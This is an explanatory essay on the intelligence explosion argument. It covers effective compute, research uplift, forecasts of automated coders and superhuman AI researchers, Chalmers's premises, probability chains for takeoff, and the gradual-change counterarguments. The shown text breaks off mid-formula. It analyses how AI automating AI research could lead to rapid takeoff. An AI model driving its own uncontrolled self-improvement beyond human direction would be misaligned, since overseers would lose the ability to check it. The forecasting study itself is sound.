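# The conditional premises of the intelligence explosion argument, and what automated AI research does to AI timelines

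## What an intelligence explosion and an AI timeline are

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI so effectively that progress keeps accelerating. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can.

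The step can repeat, with one AI building a second, the second building a third, and each better at the job than its builder. Repetition alone does not guarantee an explosion, though. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that this kind of self-improvement might instead speed up progress by some multiple and then no further, or fizzle out quickly.

People now draw two claims from Good's idea. The bolder claim is that an intelligence explosion follows if today's methods and the available computing power are enough to reach AI of roughly human ability. The more modest claim is that AI of that level arrives sooner if AI speeds up AI research, whether or not an explosion follows.

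### How AI improves

A developer can build a more capable model by training it with more computing power, or compute, or by using better software. In *AI software progress*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques as software, since all of them let a model reach the same ability with less compute.

Gains in training compute and software efficiency multiply. Suppose that over a year, a company's training compute grows fivefold and its researchers find methods that reach a given ability with a third of the compute. Its *effective compute*, the product of compute and software efficiency, has then grown fifteenfold, so its next model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on fifteen times last year's compute.

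Those numbers are close to real ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the yearly saving in compute from better techniques and data at about threefold. Multiplied together, these gains become very large over several years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, which came out about four years apart. Raw compute rose roughly 10,000-fold and software efficiency perhaps 80-fold, so effective compute rose somewhat less than a million-fold.

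The software figure is the least certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and at 60 the company in the example would have gained 300-fold. The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this experimentally and found that gains that hold at every scale make up only a minor share of the total. Many improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so a figure that fits a leading company would overstate what a small laboratory gained.

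Finding better software takes research labour. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this labour into two kinds of job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get compute. Research engineers write and debug code, assemble datasets and make sure long experiments don't crash.

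Both need compute to do this because researchers must run experiments to develop and check new methods, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. AI development therefore needs compute for training each model and for discovering how to train the next one.

Once AI does some of the research it matters a third time, because AI researchers run on compute too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the effective number of such researchers as

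$$N = K C^{\gamma},$$

where $K$ is the compute that runs them, $C$ is the capability of the AI, and $\gamma$ sets how much a gain in capability adds to the value of each one's work. If $C$ goes up, so does $N$. More effective researchers find better software, and better software raises $C$ again. This is Good's loop in modern notation, with compute for experiments as an obvious place for it to stick.

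### AGI and the milestones before it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The term has so many other definitions that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, mostly uses narrower milestones instead.

*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, in part or in full. It is a very elastic term. An assistant that fixes one bug falls under it, and so does a company whose AI runs every stage of research without human staff. Two of the narrower milestones are more useful because each rests on a choice that a company could actually face:

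- An *Automated Coder* is AI for which a leading company would give up its human programmers sooner than give up the AI.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is AI that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI.

The main difference between them is research taste, meaning good judgement about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from the results. An AI without it could still write excellent code for experiments that aren't worth running.

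The AI Futures Project also limits how much compute the AI can use at both milestones. Its Automated Coder must keep a present-day project moving as fast as human programmers without AI would, using no more than 5% of the project's compute. Its Superhuman AI Researcher must match a staff who all have the top researcher's research taste, using 1%. A limit is needed because an AI that used the whole data centre to replace the staff would leave no compute for experiments.

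Both milestones can arrive before AGI, since an AI might run a first-rate research programme and still make a poor lawyer or sales manager. The AI Futures Project accordingly has a separate milestone for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This standard is somewhat stricter than AGI, and in the project's account of takeoff, AI meets it after the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. Good defined his machine as surpassing people at everything, but his argument relies only on its skill at designing machines, so the acceleration could be well under way before AGI arrives. AGI could also come first, because an AGI might be no better at research than an ordinary skilled researcher and so fall short of the Superhuman AI Researcher.

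### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline, in this field, is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone is reached. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August 2026 for the arrival of an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
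| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The middle column gives each forecaster's median, the date that the milestone is as likely to come before as after. The outer columns mark where the early and late tails begin, which cover dates the forecaster thinks unlikely but possible. Lifland's early tail begins about two and a half years before his median, and his late tail about forty years after it. The three forecasters nearly agree on how soon an Automated Coder might come but disagree by decades on how late, which the medians alone don't show. The forecasts are conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible, and all three forecasters have since moved towards earlier dates.

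Many readers mistook the title of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) for a prediction that AGI would arrive that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. When a distribution is lopsided, one year can be more likely than any other even though more than half of the probability falls in later years.

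The date an AI timeline gives depends on the milestone being forecast. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and of 2116 for when all human occupations could be fully automated. The medians are 69 years apart, even though the two milestones sound nearly equivalent.

*Takeoff* is the period from AI that can do AI research to AI far beyond human ability. Forecasters give its length a probability distribution, separate from their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In December 2025, Lifland put a 30% chance on less than a year passing between an Automated Coder and superintelligence, and 60% on less than three years. Even if he had known the exact date of the Automated Coder, he would still have seen a 40% chance that superintelligence would take more than three years to follow.

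How AI timelines relate to takeoff speed is disputed. In the AI Futures Model, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, partly because settings that make automation powerful before the milestones also make it powerful after them. Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, is not sure this is right. He suggests that if the crucial methods arrive late, an enormous stock of compute may have accumulated by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

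Automated research can affect both when AGI arrives and how quickly AI improves afterward. Before AGI, it shortens the wait. If six years of progress remained at the old pace, a steady doubling of that pace would cut the wait to three years, even without an intelligence explosion. Once AI does all or nearly all of the research, an explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Toner and colleagues describe how acceleration might compound. In their account, AI takes over a growing share of the work until no human step is left, and capabilities then expand rapidly if no persistent bottleneck emerges. The experts at their workshop disagreed on whether one would.

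### Uplift and the pace of progress

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI help multiplies the output of the people who use it. The *pace of progress* is how fast AI capability improves, relative to its rate before AI helped. The two are easy to confuse, so a report that AI has made researchers four times more productive can be mistaken for a report that AI itself is improving four times faster.

Suppose a programmer needs four days to write the code for an experiment, which then runs for six days on the company's machines. With AI help, she writes the code in two days. Her uplift on coding is 2, but each round of the project now takes eight days instead of ten, so the project moves only 1.25 times as fast. Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, each round would still take six days, so the project could move at most about 1.7 times as fast as it did without AI.

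Real research is less rigid than this, since a team with time to spare can choose its experiments better or run several at once. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a productivity figure that the AI company Anthropic gave for its model Mythos Preview, uses a softer rule. It supposes that the speed of research on algorithms varies as

$$(\text{speed of staff})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}.$$

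If everyone works four times as fast and compute stays the same, research on algorithms goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research estimates that two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and the other third from larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. Overall progress is therefore roughly 1.75 times as fast (two thirds of 2.15, plus the unchanged third). To double the original pace, the staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

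The exponents are educated guesses. Redwood Research also considers labour exponents of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those the same fourfold uplift yields an overall pace of about 1.3 or 2.1. The uplift needed for a doubling also depends on what an author wants to double. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, borrows the 0.55 exponent and finds that a doubling requires an uplift of about 3.5. His figure is lower because he leaves out the step for larger training runs.

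"Uplift" is also ambiguous. The calculation above requires a strict sense, in which an uplift of four means that a company would be indifferent between its AI tools and a staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast without AI. Hiring four times as many people helps much less, because they have to coordinate and cannot all work on the same step. The share of code that AI writes is even harder to convert into uplift, since it can reach 90% while the staff are nowhere near ten times as fast.

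The relation also changes over time, because ideas get harder to find. A company that speeds up uses up its easy discoveries sooner, and each later gain takes more work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that an uplift of roughly 4 to 9 would be enough to double the pace at first, but that after several months at the doubled pace the uplift might need to be around 10, and would have to keep rising to maintain that pace. She was writing about METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast as in the year before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a 1.7-fold pace to AI on the same evidence, and stress that this is a much bigger deal than employees being 1.7 times as productive.

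## The argument, premise by premise

*An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, is an unusual defence of the intelligence explosion because its author does not expect one any time soon. The author doubts that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will ever become AGI, but sets out in four steps how an explosion might happen anyway:

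1. AI can write code well enough to carry out small tasks.
2. Some of those tasks are useful in machine learning research.
3. AI will therefore speed up AI research.
4. More capable AI will help more, which will speed up research further, and so on until progress explodes.

The skeptic has no doubt that AI can code and that some of the code helps researchers, and is almost certain that this will speed up research. The skeptic is less sure that an explosion will follow, because self-improvement might start and then peter out.

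The skeptic changed their mind about the risk after considering that language models could speed up the search for AGI even if they cannot become AGI themselves and a rival approach can. The post's example of a rival is neurosymbolic AI, which adds explicit logic to neural networks and which Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, favours. Neurosymbolic AI researchers write code and run experiments like other AI researchers, and a language model can help with both. It may help a good deal, because AI research has clear measures of success and language models do best where success is easy to measure.

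The skeptic concludes that if AI can speed up AI research, timelines should shorten. The skeptic also concludes that *if* AGI is somewhere on the current technology tree, and people can find it within present technological and computing limits, then it hardly matters whether language models themselves become AGI. The *current technology tree* is everything people could develop from today's AI methods and their known alternatives without a wholly new science. The skeptic admits that the second "if" is "carrying a lot of weight", and suspects that AGI is not on the tree.

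### The five premises

The post runs several claims together. Pulled apart, they make five premises and three conclusions:

1. AI can do useful parts of AI research.
2. Developers will use it for this, and research will speed up.

   *So forecasters should expect AGI sooner than they otherwise would.*

3. AGI lies on the current technology tree.
4. The available compute is enough to find AGI and to run it.

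   *So AGI will come, and come sooner, whether or not language models become AGI.*

5. Each gain in AI's ability to do research yields enough further gain to keep progress accelerating.

   *So there will be an intelligence explosion, and takeoff will be fast.*

The skeptic's closing conditional omits the premise about sustained acceleration, which appears afterwards as a doubt in a list of six unanswered questions. Two others are whether human-level ability needs far more compute than anyone has and whether AGI can be reached. The rest are about the nature of intelligence: whether it has a ceiling not far above the best human minds, whether AI will stay brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, and whether a good long-term memory means a poorer short-term one.

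### Expecting AGI sooner

It is largely settled that AI helps with AI research. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues were already describing AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. Using AI does not guarantee faster work, and the skeptic cites an experiment from about a year before the post in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. But that experiment tested older models, and Lifland and colleagues' recent estimate for Anthropic points to a clear speed-up.

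A forecaster can accept that AGI will come sooner without believing that it is on the technology tree. Suppose she puts a 40% chance on AGI needing a wholly new science. Even if faster AI research makes no difference in that case, it moves the other 60% of her probability towards earlier dates, so her overall forecast gets earlier. The skeptic wonders whether people must fully understand genetics and neuroscience before they can build AGI, but AI could speed up those sciences too, so the 40% might also move a little earlier.

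The forecaster does have to assume that AI speeds up the kind of research that leads to AGI. A commenter on Greenblatt's *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed up* (2026), a technical note by an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to doubt this. Language models learn deep new skills mainly when a company trains the next version. Between versions, a model may reason 200 times as fast as a person, but only with the skills it had on release. Such models could build the next version without human help and still be slow at problems that require learning one hard thing after another, which may include finding a successor to language models.

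A reply in the same discussion is that AI able to automate everything within the current approach would have to be at least passable at finding significant advances in general, so I. J. Good's loop would start after all. The two sides did not settle this. If the commenter is right, the neurosymbolic researcher gets her code sooner but not her ideas any faster, so her timeline should still shorten, but by less than the skeptic fears. Despite these doubts, the commenter gives a 50% chance that a takeoff starts by 2032 or 2033.

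### Getting to AGI

Knowing that AGI is possible would not tell a forecaster when to expect it. The skeptic thinks AGI is possible because people exist and blind trial and error produced them. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues similarly that if evolution reached human-level intelligence mechanically and without foresight, then people, who have foresight, should be able to reach it much faster.

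Chalmers uses "much faster" to mean within centuries. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 can accept his whole argument, so the argument can't explain why their timelines differ.

The premise that AGI is reachable is hard to separate from the premise that there is enough compute to reach it. With unlimited compute, almost any approach might lead to AGI, including simulating evolution until something intelligent emerges. In practice, the two premises together mean that AGI is reachable at a price somebody can pay.

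The skeptic's wording refers to current limits, which is stricter than the argument requires. Effective compute is growing fast, so the relevant amount is what developers will have when they find the right method. AI-assisted research also affects this premise, because a company that finds efficient methods sooner can reach AGI with a smaller data centre.

### From AGI to an explosion

Even if AGI arrived early, with compute to spare, and did all AI research, there might still be no intelligence explosion. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence makes possible only a 5% increase in the next generation, which makes possible a 2.5% increase in the one after, and so on. AI keeps improving AI forever, but the total improvement is only about 21%.

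A comment on Greenblatt's note contains a simple model that shows where the threshold lies. Suppose that AI does all the research and that compute keeps growing at a steady rate. Growing compute yields some software progress, which improves the AI researchers. Let $g$ be the amount of further progress that each unit of progress then makes possible. If $g$ is below 1, one unit of progress from outside the loop ends up yielding

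$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

units in all. At $g = 0.5$ the loop doubles the pace of software progress, and at $g = 2/3$ it triples it. The pace then stays at the higher level. If $g$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and progress accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

Greenblatt counts crossing this line as an explosion only if the acceleration lasts long enough to produce a large amount of progress, such as four years' worth in a single year.

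AI progress can be very fast even without an intelligence explosion. Greenblatt looked at a run of the AI Futures Model that barely misses an explosion. In the year after AI fully automates AI research in that run, AI still makes a little over two years' worth of progress, enough to go from automated research to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The *Speed-up calculator* from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates this kind of gain for readers who assume no explosion.

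One can therefore consistently accept the first four premises and reject the last. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, takes roughly this position, arguing that self-improvement is real but unlikely to produce a fast takeoff. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an earlier LessWrong post, gives the usual reason, that further improvements take more effort as AI gets better.

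### An explosion without AGI

The argument also understates the case for an explosion, which requires only AI that is skilled at AI research, not AGI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from AI that can run all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing new systems. If better software improves these AI researchers faster than new discoveries get harder to make, progress accelerates on existing hardware.

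Doubting that AGI is on the technology tree, as the skeptic does, is not enough to rule out an intelligence explosion. One would also have to doubt that an AI able to do all AI research is on the tree. That is harder to defend, especially for the skeptic, who thinks language models are well suited to AI research.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to bring about superintelligence across all domains. Chalmers anticipated this difficulty. He pointed out that an intelligence explosion needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, but that people care about it because of other abilities, such as doing science or making peace. If those abilities don't improve along with programming, the result could be a system that is extremely good at programming and little else. His partial answer is that a system that excels at designing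 AI doesn't need every ability itself, as long as it can build other systems that have them.

### Where Chalmers puts the conditions

Chalmers's argument is the best-known attempt to turn Good's idea into premises, and it distributes the conditions differently. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues that:

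1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Soon after" means within decades. Each premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war, another disaster, or a decision not to build the next system.

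This rider would also cover shortages of compute, since Chalmers lists limited resources among the defeaters. A reader could therefore accept his conclusion and still think an explosion unlikely, because chips or electricity might run out. Chalmers did not expect this in 2010. He considered software the main bottleneck and thought foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+. The skeptic's post is more useful here because it makes compute one of the conditions a reader has to judge.

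The skeptic's condition that AGI be on the current technology tree is a narrower version of Chalmers's first premise. Chalmers would count any route to human-level AI, even one unlike today's methods, such as a detailed simulation of a human brain.

Chalmers defends the step from AI to AI+, which is not listed separately among the five premises, by arguing that people will create AI by an *extendible* method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible in this sense, because nobody has found a way to improve it that reliably yields geniuses. Brain simulation has the same weakness, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.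 If AGI came from a method that is not extendible, progress might stall at about human level.

Chalmers's premises don't include AI speeding up research before AGI. In his main account, people build the first human-level AI without AI help, so his argument gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. He did remark that the loop of AI building better AI could in principle start from a system well below human level, but he thought it far from obvious that such a system would exist. Today's models at least partly fit that description, since they help build their successors, though people still direct much of the work.

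The step from AI+ to AI++ depends mainly on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This thesis is similar to the premise about sustained acceleration but weaker. If every generation were 10% better than the last and took just as long to build, AI would eventually surpass people by any given margin, but progress would never accelerate. To argue that progress would be fast, Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Thorstad, a philosopher who argues against the singularity hypothesis, treats rapid acceleration as part of the hypothesis itself.

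Chalmers later wrote *The Singularity: A Reply* to answer 26 commentaries on his article. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that his argument might largely depend on it. He also repeated a parody of the argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. It defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Since training teachers is one of those activities, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

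Hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion, in which good teachers train even better teachers, although the argument for one has the same form as Good's. A teacher who is 10% better probably does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits how far the process could go. AI design may well be different, but the form of the argument doesn't show that it is, so we need evidence about AI design.

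### Multiplying the premises

A forecaster who wants a single number can give each condition a probability and multiply. Suppose she puts the chance that AI speeds up AI research at 0.9. If it does, she gives a 0.6 chance that AGI is on the technology tree. If that is also true, she gives 0.8 for enough compute, and if all of these hold, 0.5 for gains large enough to keep progress accelerating. The chance that everything holds is

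$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \approx 0.22.$$

| Conclusion | What has to hold | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AGI comes sooner, if it comes | AI speeds up AI research | 0.9 |
| AGI comes, and comes sooner | The above, AGI is on the tree, and compute suffices | 0.43 |
| An intelligence explosion follows | All of the above, and gains sustain acceleration | 0.22 |

The numbers are illustrative, though the 0.5 is close to a published estimate. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives a chance of about 50% that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside any human action to slow it. The 0.9 is probably too low by now, but raising it to 1 would increase the final figure only to 0.24, so nearly all the remaining disagreement is about the other three numbers.

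Each factor has to be conditional on the earlier ones. The 0.8 for compute, for example, assumes that AGI is on the tree. If it isn't, no amount of compute will produce AGI from today's methods, so the overall chance that compute suffices is only 0.48 (0.6 × 0.8). Using 0.48 in the chain would count the doubt about the tree twice and give a final figure of 0.13.

Multiplying also goes wrong when one underlying fact affects several conditions. One such fact is the number of much better algorithms still undiscovered. If there are many, AGI is more likely to be within reach, it will probably need less compute, and researchers will take longer to run out of improvements.

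Suppose the forecaster thinks it equally likely that good algorithms are plentiful or scarce, and gives these chances:

| Condition | If plentiful | If scarce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is on the tree | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Compute suffices | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Gains sustain acceleration | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For simplicity, this example treats the conditions as independent within each case. The averages are the same 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 as before, and multiplying them by the 0.9 again gives 0.22. But all three conditions hold together 68% of the time if good algorithms are plentiful and 4% of the time if they are scarce, which averages 36%. With the 0.9 included, the chance of an explosion is 0.33. The estimate is higher only because the forecaster now accounts for the conditions' tendency to succeed or fail together.

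Some connections have the opposite effect. Greenblatt points out that by the time AI can do all of the research, it will already have sped research up a great deal and made many of the easier discoveries. More help from AI before full automation may therefore leave less to discover afterwards.

The chain also counts only one route to an explosion. Even if AGI is not on the tree (a chance of 0.4 in the example), AI might still become able to do all AI research. If the chance of that is 0.3, and the chance of sustained acceleration stays at 0.5, this second route adds about 0.05 and brings the total from 0.22 to 0.27.

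AI could also sustain acceleration through hardware. Forethought puts the chance that AI could do this just by designing better chips at about 65%, and the chance that AI and robots could do it by building more chips at about 80%. These can't be added to the 50% for software, because the same world might allow all three. But the chance that at least one works can't be lower than the highest of the three, so anyone who accepts Forethought's figures and counts acceleration from any source should set the last factor to at least 0.8. Using 0.8 raises the total, including the route that bypasses AGI, to 0.43. Some of the added probability comes from slower explosions, because factories take longer to build than software takes to write.

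Leaving out a condition biases the estimate upwards instead, and the five premises leave out the one that worried Chalmers most. He thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, meaning that people or AI systems would choose not to build the next generation or would stop others from building it. Forethought's percentages also exclude such choices. If the forecaster gave a 0.75 chance that nobody stops the process, her estimate would fall from 0.43 to 0.32.

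## Why some expect a takeoff and others only faster progress

Some researchers expect that if AI comes to do most of the work of AI research, a takeoff will follow within a few years. Others expect research to speed up but the world to change over decades, as it did after the arrival of electricity. Some of those who expect gradual change doubt that full automation is near, but they argue that their conclusion would hold even if it came.

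### The case for a takeoff

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put numbers on the takeoff view in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI companies to have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027. He assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one), and that leading models would keep costing about as much per token as they did then. On these assumptions, the chips could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred that a leading company had at the time. They could instead run 1 million copies of a model at about 100 times human speed.

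Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient every year, which comes to roughly 100,000-fold in a decade. He thought this gain would be a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from AI already as good as expert researchers.

Aschenbrenner claims that a roughly million-fold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because the 100 million AI researchers would have to share the same computers for their experiments. He considers this the most important bottleneck, but gives several reasons why AI could still get ten times as much out of the available compute. Researchers can try many ideas on small models first. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took only eight chips and a few days to train. AI could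 also check code much more thoroughly before running it. Colleagues at AI companies told Aschenbrenner that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Finally, AI might learn to predict results, as some people already can. An intern told him about a supervisor who kept turning down experiments because the outcome was obvious in advance.

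These are informed guesses, and Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury gave him a reason to doubt them. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute less to leading models than perhaps a thousand people at the companies that build them. Bradbury thought this was because academics lack compute. If so, adding researchers without adding compute would not help much. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had been working on other problems and did not know what the companies knew. Either explanation could be right, so the comparison doesn't show how much extra researchers would achieve.

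Aschenbrenner also allowed for a slower run-up, in which AI speeds up the work 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. A year later, AI does more than 90% of the work and progress is at least three times as fast. The tenfold pace arrives in 2028 or 2029. The early part of this schedule has held up well, since Lifland and colleagues estimate that the overall pace of progress at Anthropic is already 1.7 times as fast.

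AI companies and people who follow them now make similar forecasts. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, still far below 100 million. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a trend towards AI that designs its own successor but calls this outcome "not inevitable".

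Aschenbrenner's takeoff relies almost entirely on better software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, two of which involve hardware.

In the *software loop*, AI finds better software, which in turn improves AI. In the *chip technology loop*, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories can make better chips. Better chips make AI more capable, and more capable AI designs the next chips. In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories to make more chips. The extra chips train and run more AI, which designs better robots to build more factories.

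| Loop | Main delay in each round | Estimated room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make the new chips | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

Software is likely to come first because it needs no new factories. A company can change its training methods and have a better model in about three months, or sooner if the change works on a model it has already trained. AI companies can also observe and record their own work, which makes it easier to automate. Chip research is harder to learn from outside because specialists often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice and the experiments are physical. Automating chip production would first require much better robots.

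Hardware makes sustained acceleration more likely. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance at 50% with software alone, about 75% with chip technology added, and about 90% with all three loops, again leaving aside human obstacles.

They describe three possible scenarios. In the gradual one, better software and chip technology aren't enough to speed up AI progress, so it starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates as robots build more factories. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until hardware catches up. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips. Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold gain falls between the bumpy and rapid scenarios.

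The room for software improvement is very uncertain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suppose that the first AI to match top experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person needs to learn. Closing that gap is possible in principle, because the human brain already learns that efficiently. A further ten-million-fold improvement would require learning more efficiently than the brain does, and there is no known example of that.

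### The case for gradual change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish AI methods, the applications built with them, and the adoption of those applications, and argue that each moves at its own speed.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) forecasts slow change even if AI keeps improving. After developers make a model more capable, somebody has to build a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Any of these steps can take years. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used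 them on any given day.

This argument is about AI's effects on society, so it could be right even if a takeoff happened. AI might become far better than people at research while most courts and hospitals worked much as before. But Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of superintelligence, which they consider either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which AI will surpass people. In their view, people owe their abilities largely to their tools, including AI, so better AI makes people more capable too. They also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has to change the world. They accept that AI can far outperform people in chess, where large amounts of computation give it a decisive advantage, but think that few real tasks are like this. In election forecasting, for example, much of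 the remaining error comes from things that nobody can know in advance, and they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than a trained team with simple software.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that self-improvement would not change their conclusion, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system. They still made this argument in May 2026, when their newsletter listed product development, organisational change and regulation among the obstacles between a new capability and its economic effect (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

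In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues instead that the takeoff view assumes too much growth. He is willing to grant that AI could approach human intelligence and improve itself, but he doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until AI was as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, since rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model of world population extended the accelerating growth of the time and arrived at an infinite population by 2026.

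He gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish have already bitten. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research yielded more than forty new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount after inflation yielded less than one.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Hardware runs into physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
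- Intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in compute has brought only steady gains in performance.

These points put the burden of proof on people who predict a takeoff, but they don't imply that AI progress will stay near its present pace. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. They become a serious obstacle when AI has to improve by many orders of magnitude.

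The economist Charles Jones is more exact about bottlenecks. A simple version of his point is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $k$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

times as fast. When AI does 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% still takes as long as it did, so the job can go at most 10 times as fast. Even a thousandfold speed-up on the 90% would bring the total to 9.9, so making AI faster still would hardly help.

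Jones calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links", like the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In AI-assisted research, people may be the weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what this means for the economy. If machines could do tasks that make up a share $p$ of all costs in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changed, total output would grow by a factor of

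$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

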